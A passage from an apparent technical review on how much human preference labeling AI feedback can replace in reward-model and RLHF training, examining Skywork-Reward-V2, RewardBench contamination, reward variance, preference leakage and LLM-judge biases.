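$$\frac{1}{(1-2\times 0.25)^2} = 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{(1-2\times 0.20)^2} \approx 2.8$$

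The required share would rise from 6% to 24% on the Anthropic pairs and from 7% to 19% on the summaries. The true share could be higher, because the method gives annotators the pairs without a clear winner, and they probably disagree more than average on those. It could be lower if annotators make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label, as Xu and colleagues expect.

They say they corrected the labels because their method selects hard pairs. Annotators' errors are concentrated in the same part of the ranking as the pairs that are hard for GPT-4o, so uncorrected errors would spread through later rounds. A developer with real annotators would face the same problem but wouldn't have 161,000 labels with which to correct the errors.

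### How Skywork-Reward-V2 uses real annotators

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used real annotators on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. More than 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models.

People worked only in the first stage, which covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds:

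1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, and what a good answer should contain.
2. People check pairs against these descriptions and decide which answer is better. They may use search engines and language models, but have to make the final judgment themselves.
3. A reward model trains on AI-labeled pairs, and the human-labeled pairs show where it makes mistakes.
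4. For each human-labeled pair, the researchers retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool. They retrieve more of them where the reward model was wrong or unsure.
5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs. Their prompt includes similar pairs that people have already labeled. The new labels join the training data, and the next round begins.

If the reward model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

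$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A correct choice by the reward model at 95% confidence adds one new pair, a correct choice at 60% adds four, and any mistake adds eight. Unlike ranking pairs by uncertainty, this method can find mistakes that the reward model makes confidently, as long as the human-labeled pairs include an example of the same kind.

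The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelers. One filter keeps a pair's original label if the best reward model from the first stage agrees with it, and otherwise uses the language models' judgment. Another filter uses a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. It keeps a pair if that model agrees with the original label and either the language models or the best reward model also agrees. About 5 million pairs passed this second filter without new labeling.

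When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models kept and 92% of the labels the models reversed. With one of the team's older reward models as the filter, the rates were 69% and 57%. The human labels from the first stage therefore seem to have improved decisions about pairs that no person had labeled.

### What the annotators contributed

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of curation in one round of the first stage, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples improved their curation by 0.9 points.

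Another experiment varied what the annotators had to work with. The starting score was 71.0.

| What annotators could use | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the AI-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models, under the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The gain of 0.4 may be due to chance, since the sets of pairs used in the three conditions could differ by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. Quick human judgments of two answers, the kind many preference datasets contain, did little for this reward model. Most of the benefit came when people had guidance and could check facts or run code. Some of that benefit may have come from the language models that helped them, but the experiment had no condition in which language models used the same tools without a person.

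The labels' agreement with the verified human labels shows a similar pattern.

| How the pairs were relabeled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models, human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

Replacing an AI label with one from an unaided person gains 6 points (*h* − *a*) on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Combining the two does better than either alone. However, the verified labels came from annotators who had used language models and followed AI-written guidelines, so comparing against them favors labels produced in a similar way.

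The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective. This selection made labeling faster and the labels more consistent, but unaided annotators had their largest advantage over AI on subjective pairs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol may miss minority preferences.

In the second stage, adding filtered pairs steadily improved the model, but adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the model trained on the starting data. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. These experiments show that human labels helped, but they don't yield a label-equivalence ratio, because nobody has trained the final model with half as many human labels.

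### What open developers disclose

The number of human labels can be uncertain even in a detailed report. Liu and colleagues started with 80,000 pairs and say that fewer than 500,000 went through full human verification. They also report that fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, that would be $8,000 to $84,000, excluding some researchers' unpaid work.

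The human share of the 26 million training pairs is therefore up to 1.9% if calculated from the stated limit, but only 0.3% to 0.5% if calculated from the weekly rate. Neither figure counts the human labels already in the public datasets. Those pairs all went into the first stage's pool, so the project also benefited from labels other developers had bought.

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of the main public datasets, which allows a rough comparison of human and AI labels. Tulu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses preference labels from language models. The last column shows accuracy on PPE Preference, a test based on votes by Arena users.

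| Training data | Source of the labels | Average of seven benchmarks | Accuracy on Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Trained annotators | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| Tulu 3, mixture for the 8B model | Language models | 68.7 | 63.9 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| Arena, 100,000 votes | Arena users | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| All public datasets combined | Mixed | 68.9 | 65.5 |

The datasets differ in size, prompts and answers, so small differences in their scores are weak evidence about the labels. HelpSteer3 and the AI-labeled datasets have nearly the same average. The Arena votes produced a much lower average but the best predictions of other Arena votes, 5.5 points better than Tulu 3's labels. Human labels were most useful here for predicting the choices of people like those who supplied them.

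## Does a high RewardBench score show that human labels were not needed?

Much of the evidence for self-training comes from RewardBench, where He and colleagues' self-trained reward model came within about two points of a fully supervised one. A high score shows that a reward model can distinguish sound answers from flawed ones and often identify when a refusal is appropriate. It is weak evidence that human labels were not needed, because human preferences determined few of the benchmark's correct answers and because training with a higher-scoring reward model doesn't reliably produce a better policy.

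### Who decided the right answers

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, taken mostly from existing tests. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher.

| Category | Pairs | What made an answer the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A much stronger model wrote it, or GPT-4 rated it far higher |
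| Chat Hard | 456 | In most pairs, it follows the prompt, while the other answer has a flaw that is easy to miss |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request (490 pairs) or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful (250 pairs) |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | It is working code rather than buggy code (984 pairs), or a reference solution rather than a model's wrong one (447 pairs) |

In the easiest Chat pairs, for example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the right answers and the far weaker Alpaca 7B wrote the wrong ones. People then read the pairs and removed doubtful ones, including about 10% of those based on GPT-4's ratings. When GPT-4 had given two answers similar ratings, they differed mostly in style, and the researchers kept its ranking if they could see some reason for it. Lambert and colleagues list the shortage of human preference data among the benchmark's limitations.

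The original benchmark had a fifth part, Prior Sets, with about 17,000 pairs from older datasets. Most of their labels came from people. Because these labels are noisy, Lambert and colleagues gave the part half the weight of the others:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

ArmoRM, an open reward model, scores 89.0 by this formula. Later papers list it at 90.8, the plain average of the first four categories, without Prior Sets. The averages in He et al. also leave out Prior Sets, which contains most of the human preferences.

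Leaving out Prior Sets can hide large differences. Zephyr-7B-beta, a policy trained with DPO on UltraFeedback's AI labels, can be used as a reward model through the DPO formula, and it scores 95.3% on Chat but only 52.2% on Prior Sets, close to guessing. The AI labels may not be the cause, since models trained with DPO generally did poorly on Prior Sets. Starling-RM-34B, a conventional reward model from a project on AI feedback, scored 71.4% on Prior Sets without training on those datasets.

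### Length, polish and refusals

According to He and colleagues, the right answer tends to be the longer one in Chat and the shorter one in Chat Hard. Lambert and colleagues say they designed RewardBench so that the right answers are about as long as the wrong ones or shorter, which seems to conflict with the claim about Chat. But they included 95 Chat pairs from two models whose answers have nearly the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters). Reward models do worse on these than on the other easy Chat pairs, so length probably helps them elsewhere in Chat.

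A stronger model's answers also tend to be better written, so a reward model can do well on Chat by favoring polish. In 319 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, the wrong answer is designed to mislead, for example by replying fluently to a slightly different question. A reward model that chose the wrong answer in all 319 and the right one in the rest would score 30%. Starling-RM-34B chose correctly in 91% of the ordinary LLMBar pairs, but in only 31% of the LLMBar pairs where the wrong answer fits a closely related prompt.

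Safety scores below 50% have a similar explanation. A reward model that always prefers a refusal gets 490 of the 740 pairs right, or 66%, and one that always prefers the answer that complies gets 34%. The paper's averages fit weights with the counts for two subsets swapped, which would make these figures 79% and 21%. Either way, a score well below 50% usually means that the model has learned to score helpful answers highly but not when to prefer a refusal. UltraRM-13B, for instance, preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests but got 95% of the harmless requests right.

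This probably explains why He and colleagues' Gemma model scored only 31% on safety before self-training. It also means that a model could gain 8 to 15 points on the four-category average by switching from always complying to always refusing, without getting any better at judging which requests are harmful. PairRM's safety score rose to 89% with self-training, which is more than constant refusal would earn, so PairRM must have learned to tell some harmful requests from harmless ones.

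### Overlap with training data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 80,000 preference pairs. The model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. People had labeled 17% of the pairs, GPT-4 had labeled 10%, and the reward model ArmoRM had labeled the other 73%.

The benchmark's maintainers then told the team that about 5,000 training prompts seemed to overlap with RewardBench. The prompts came from a synthetic dataset written by Llama 3.1 405B. The maintainers suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. Synthetic training data can therefore include test prompts that the developers never collected themselves.

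Liu and colleagues used the maintainers' script to look for shared sequences of more than seven words in several datasets. They also released a corrected version of their own dataset.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, corrected | 460 | 445 |

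He and colleagues tested self-training on the Preference 700K mixture, so about 27% of the benchmark's prompts had a match in their data. This overlap doesn't clearly favor self-training, because the model given all the labels was trained on the original labels for those prompts, while the self-trained model was trained mostly on its own.

Removing the contaminated pairs raised the Skywork scores from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the overlap made no clear difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's.

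A dataset can also suit a benchmark without sharing its prompts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5 after training on the 80,000 Skywork pairs and 86.9 after training on Preference 700K. Based on RewardBench alone, almost 90% of the labels seem unnecessary, even without self-training. Nearly all of the difference comes from Chat Hard, where the score rose from 67.3 to 87.3. The smaller dataset includes 8,504 pairs in which the rejected answer looks well written but contains an error, much like the misleading answers in Chat Hard. Another 6,709 pairs follow the same rule as RewardBench's safety category, with refusals preferred for harmful prompts and answers for harmless ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the quality of their data, but the data's resemblance to the test could explain much of it.

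With further filtering, they reached a score of 96.8. They did not release that model, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected a better reward model or overfitting to the benchmark. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the problem gets worse over time for any fixed benchmark, as its contents enter training data.

### RewardBench 2

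*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the old prompts. About 70% of the 1,865 new ones are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five of the six categories, a reward model has to find the one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above the wrong ones without strongly favoring one right answer over another.

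Human preferences again play a small part. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. Short programs checked whether answers obeyed instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". For math, the researchers took the majority answer among models and then checked every item by hand.

Scores fell by about 20 points on average. The original Skywork models dropped from 93.8 to 75.8 and from 92.5 to 73.1. Much of the drop is due to the format, which requires a reward model to score the right answer above three wrong ones. A model that is right on 90% of individual pairs would do this only 73% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. The true figure would be somewhat higher because all three comparisons involve the same right answer.

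Malik and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict how well reward models choose among answers. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model on seven tests, including math, coding and factual questions. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models, using PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. Very weak reward models produced worse policies. Among reward models that suited the policy, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Reward models built from a different base model often failed to improve the policy at all, even when they had top scores. So Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward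 model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

The highest score in their ranking was 84.1, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Researchers still used both benchmarks in mid-2026, though not always in comparable ways. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 items to develop guidance for its judges, and tests the judges on the rest.

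### A test built on human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human preferences on both sides of the comparison. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. It also has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from one model, so a reward model has to tell right answers from wrong ones in the same style.

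To see which scores matter, they had nine reward models rank answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a copy of Llama on each set of rankings with DPO. Arena users compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes. For six of the nine reward models, Liu and colleagues list a RewardBench average:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
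| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 1172 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 1200 |

Llama scored 1178 before this training, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. So the leaderboard's top reward model brought no measurable improvement, while the one with the lowest RewardBench score in the table produced the best policy. The correlation between RewardBench score and policy score across these six reward models is about −0.7, and Frick and colleagues also found a negative correlation with RewardBench. But all six RewardBench scores are within five points of each other, so this doesn't mean that a reward model scoring 60 would be as good as one scoring 90.

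Accuracy on the human votes was one of the best predictors of how people rated the policies. The correlation was 0.77, but with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the ratings slightly better, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. The researchers compared many measures on the same nine models, so the top measures may have ranked highest partly by chance. They tested only one base model and only DPO, so the result may not hold for other base models or training methods.

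### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

RewardBench accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning also depends on their size. For example, a hypothetical policy might be equally likely to write an excellent answer or a mediocre one.

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Rewards from model 1 | Rewards from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
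| Mediocre | 50% | 0.98 | −0.40 |
| Gibberish | Almost never | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, and model 2 ranks only one correctly. But how fast the policy shifts toward the excellent answer is proportional to the difference between the two rewards it receives, which is 0.02 with model 1 and 0.80 with model 2. The policy therefore starts to improve 40 times as fast with the less accurate model. Training with model 2 could go wrong later if the policy writes gibberish and gets a high reward for it.

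Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They measure how far a reward model spreads out the answers that the policy is likely to write, and call this the reward variance. The training time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least

$$t \ge c \,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

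where c depends on the size of the improvement, the drift penalty and the policy, but not on the reward model's accuracy. As the variance approaches zero, the time grows without limit, even if every ranking is right. Choosing the best of several answers is different, because only the order matters there and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. That fits Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts this kind of selection much better than it predicts reinforcement learning.

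Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also built one that ranked all the answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers |
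|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Built to rank perfectly | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the perfectly accurate model, which the researchers designed to improve the policy slowly. Variance and accuracy combined predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, policies trained on the imperfect rewards stopped improving sooner and could get worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise argues that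 reward errors affect training in different ways and should not all be treated as harmful.

The table also shows how a fixed benchmark can mislead studies of label saving. Of the three reward models, the one trained on UltraFeedback answers was the most accurate on UltraFeedback-style answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. RewardBench's answers also come from models other than the policy. A developer who replaces fresh labels on the policy's answers with pseudo-labels on a public dataset could therefore keep the same RewardBench score but get a reward model that is worse for training the policy.

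### What a matching score establishes

Suppose two reward models share the same base model, one trained on a few human labels and the other on many, and both score 85 on RewardBench. The extra labels then made no measurable difference to how well the model recognizes working code, on-topic answers and appropriate refusals. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers to checkable questions may not need the extra labels.

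The two models could still differ in how well they predict what people prefer. In the Skywork team's comparison of datasets, Arena votes gave the best predictions of other users' votes but a lower benchmark average than AI labels.

Benchmark scores can also understate how much human labeling a substitute saves. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models whose scores differed by almost 19 points produced equally good policies, so a substitute that scores ten points lower might still produce an equally good policy. To find out, a developer would have to train the same policy with both reward models and have people compare the results. Frick and colleagues collected about 2,000 comparisons per policy from volunteers. At Lambert's minimum price of $1 per label, that many would cost $2,000, far less than the price of the tens of thousands of human labels that many of these methods reportedly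 save.

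## What makes savings look larger or smaller than they are?

Researchers can misjudge the saving even when they directly compare policies trained on human labels with policies trained on AI labels. They may credit AI labels with gains that came from better-written answers, from a judge that shares the labeler's preferences, or from human work that nobody counted. In experiments that isolate these effects, better answers or a related judge can shift a win rate by about 10 points, while the gap between the two kinds of policies has often been about 2 points. Mistakes in the human labels used for testing mostly make the saving look smaller than it is.

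### Human labels inside the AI labeler

Savings can look larger than they are when the AI labeler was itself trained on human preference data. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) recommends feedback from AI "rather than humans" as a way to scale up training. Its labeler, Llama 2 Chat, answers each prompt itself, criticizes other answers in light of its own, and then picks a winner. But Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo note in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). The dependence on labeled data is more direct in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), where a small model replaces human annotators only after it has trained on such data.

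Human labels that someone else bought to train an AI labeler are free for a single developer, but they matter when estimating how much human data AI can replace overall. Suppose training a labeler took a million human labels, and 100 projects each use it to avoid buying 50,000. Together the projects save 5 million labels, or 4 million after subtracting the million used in training. With only ten such projects, training the labeler would have used more human labels than the projects saved.

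A direct test of how much RLHF improves an AI labeler would collect labels from the same model before and after RLHF, then train a policy on each set. Two existing results suggest that a labeler can be useful without RLHF, but neither shows how much RLHF would have added. PaLM 2 had not been trained with reinforcement learning when its labels matched human ones in the 2023 RLAIF study, and a pretrained Llama did about as well as GPT-4o at labeling Alpaca pairs.

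### When better answers get the credit

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) separates a preference dataset into three parts:

$$P(x,y_1,y_2,c)=\underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{prompt}}\;\underbrace{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}_{\text{answers}}\;\underbrace{p(c\mid x,y_1,y_2)}_{\text{label}}$$

A test of AI labels should change only the labels, but replacing a human dataset with a synthetic one often changes the prompts and responses too. *DCRM* (2025) describes datasets in which the preferred answer always comes from the stronger model. In such data, the label only identifies which model wrote each answer.

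Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, measured how much the quality of the answers affects training. They collected five answers of different quality for each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different combinations of these answers. The table shows its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

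| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen answers raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answers moved it by at most 2.9. Every label was correct by the reward model's standard, so label accuracy cannot explain the difference. An AI-labeled dataset with better answers could therefore produce a win rate 10 points higher than a human-labeled one, even if its labels were no better.

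The policy that minimizes the DPO loss helps explain this. If π_w is the distribution of chosen answers and π_l that of rejected ones, Pan and colleagues show that

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β is 1 and the starting model wrote the rejected answers, the right-hand side reduces to π_w, so the policy learns to write like whoever wrote the chosen answers. Developers usually set β much lower, but the experiments are consistent with this. Fine-tuning on the best answers gave a win rate of 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for DPO, which used the same chosen answers plus rejected answers from the policy itself. Judgments of quality still mattered, because the reward model had to find the best answers.

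Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in RLAIF. A common recipe was to fine-tune a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then train it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Training on the labels often raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But models fine-tuned only on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better, for every base model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing.

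Sharma and colleagues use a simulation of 100 possible answers to illustrate one possible reason that copying a teacher model can work better than learning from preferences. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The student learns less from pairs of its own answers than from copying the teacher, even when the pairs are labeled correctly, because they contain too few good answers. Sharma and colleagues caution against extending this to human feedback, since people often find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones.

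The base model can also distort a comparison. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% after training on labeled pairs that included its own answers, and 68.5% with Llama 7B's answers. Llama reached only 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. If a study trained Mistral on AI labels and Llama on human labels, the difference between the models alone could produce a gap of more than 20 points.

### When the labeler and the judge are related

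GPT-4 also judged the finished models in many of these experiments. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favor models trained on the judges' own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the copies against one another.

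Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that two judges give that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If each student's average win rate is 50%, each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins, 12 points above the average. The last column below converts the scores for other kinds of connection in the same way.

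| Connection between training data and judge | Leakage score | Approximate shift in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% | 12 points |
| A closely related model wrote them | 8.9% | 4 points |
| A more distant model from the same developer wrote them | 2.8% | 1 point |
| The judge only labeled pairs for DPO | 5.2% | 3 points |

Studies that change only the labels are closest to the last row. A 3-point shift is modest, but it is as large as many of the differences these studies are designed to measure.

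The effect also depends on the models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored −0.1% as a pair, so neither favored its own student relative to the other. They could still share a preference, which the score can't detect because it only compares the two judges with each other.

Leakage complicates Sharma and colleagues' result too. Their best models were fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers, which carries a higher risk of leakage than training on its labels. Because GPT-4 was also the judge, the advantage of simple fine-tuning may have been smaller than it looked.

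The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified with 82% accuracy which of the three students had written an answer. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the favoritism comes from style.

### Style and length

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge's errors from its biases. A judge makes an error if it overlooks a false claim, and has a bias if it prefers the false claim only when a citation accompanies it.

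*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured biases using pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In another, one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other.

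| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between the people and the judges at the top of that range is too wide to dismiss.

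If the labeler and the judge both like markdown, training on the labels can raise the win rate without improving the answers. Suppose two policies write equally good answers and differ only in how often they use markdown, with shares f_A and f_B. If a judge picks the formatted answer with probability p whenever only one is formatted, policy A's win rate is

$$W = \tfrac12 + (f_A-f_B)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

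Suppose AI labels have taught policy A to use markdown in 80% of its answers, while policy B uses it in 30%, and the answers are otherwise equally good. When only one of two answers uses markdown, an AI judge prefers that answer 85% of the time and people prefer it 57% of the time. Policy A then wins 67.5% of comparisons with the AI judge and 53.5% with people. The extra 14 points from the AI judge don't reflect any benefit to users.

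Newer judges have similar weaknesses. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and other citation-like features to one of two equivalent answers. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the added features 85.8% of the time, even though it could declare a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

Strict instructions to ignore citations removed this preference, but the judges then began to declare ties on pairs where one answer had a clearly more complete explanation. Both human annotators had preferred the more complete answer in 91 of 100 cases. A judge that declares such ties could make an inferior substitute look as good as human labels. When a separate step removed the citations before judging, the judges picked the more complete answer at least 96.5% of the time.

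### Weak human baselines

Human labels can also look more replaceable than they are when researchers don't correct errors in them. In the *RLTHF* experiments, correcting the human labels widened their lead over GPT-4o's labels on the Anthropic pairs from 1.8 points to 6.5, so how replaceable they looked depended on which version was used as the baseline.

If every human-label model scores 2.2 points below what better training would achieve, the label-equivalence ratio is four times too high on a learning curve as shallow as the one in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

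### Human work that label counts leave out

A method that uses few labels may still rely on a good deal of other human work:

- **Prompts.** Sharma and colleagues used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Their AI labels needed these prompts, but a count of human labels would be zero.
- **Examples in the labeling prompt.** The same study showed the labeler two descriptions of an ophthalmologist's job and explained why the serious one was better than the joke. Such examples can have a large effect. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a language model decide whether answers to questions about videos were correct. When three of its four examples were correct answers, it accepted 86% of the answers on one benchmark, compared with 56.5% for the human consensus.
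- **Labels used for tuning.** Ahmad and colleagues also tried five different single examples. The best appeared to raise accuracy by 16.1 points over using no example, but the average gain was only 5.9. A developer needs trustworthy labels to know which example is best, and reporting only that one overstates the gain.
- **Pairs with hidden labels.** Self-training studies often take a labeled dataset and hide most of the labels. The dataset's creators may already have removed pairs that were too close to call. If annotators discard a fifth of the pairs they see, it takes 125,000 judgments to produce 100,000 clean pairs. A developer with a raw pool would have to deal with the other 25,000.

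Adding prompts and preference labels together would be misleading, because they are different kinds of work. But preference labels used for tuning belong in the label count. If a method trains on 500 human labels and uses 3,000 more for tuning, counting all 3,500 cuts its label-equivalence ratio by a factor of seven.

### Errors in the human test labels

When researchers treat human labels as the truth, an AI labeler loses credit every time it is right and the person is wrong. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed on 85% of the answers from one benchmark. If they made independent mistakes equally often, each was right about 91.8% of the time. An AI labeler that is right 95% of the time would then match one annotator's labels at a rate of

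$$0.95\times0.918+0.05\times0.082\approx 87.6\%$$

The AI labeler is more accurate than the annotator, but it appears to be wrong on one answer in eight when scored against the annotator's labels. Even a perfect labeler would score only 91.8% against those labels. Using the majority vote of three such annotators instead would raise that cap to about 98%.

The same noise can also make a substitute look better than it is by shrinking differences. A labeler that is right 85% of the time would score 79.3% here, and a true gap of 10 points would show up as 8.4. A substitute that is really 5.5 points worse would appear only 4.6 points worse, and could seem to meet a 5-point non-inferiority margin. The gap recovered stays the same on average, because the noise shrinks both differences in that fraction by the same proportion.

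Majority votes don't help when annotators tend to make the same mistake. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer in different tones, then asked crowdworkers to check the answers for factual errors using Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked about 300 answers themselves.

| Tone of the answer | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers |
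|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers' sample is too small to show whether assertive answers contain more errors than default ones. But crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in both, and reported the fewest in the most confident-sounding answers. Other annotators' ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, although good answers may also sound more assertive.

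Crowdworkers often prefer confident answers even when they are false, so an AI labeler that catches the falsehoods will often disagree with them. A policy trained on crowdworkers' labels may win human comparisons because it has learned to sound confident, which would make human labels look more valuable than they are. If the AI labeler also favors a confident tone, the mistakes it shares with crowdworkers count as agreement and make the savings look larger.

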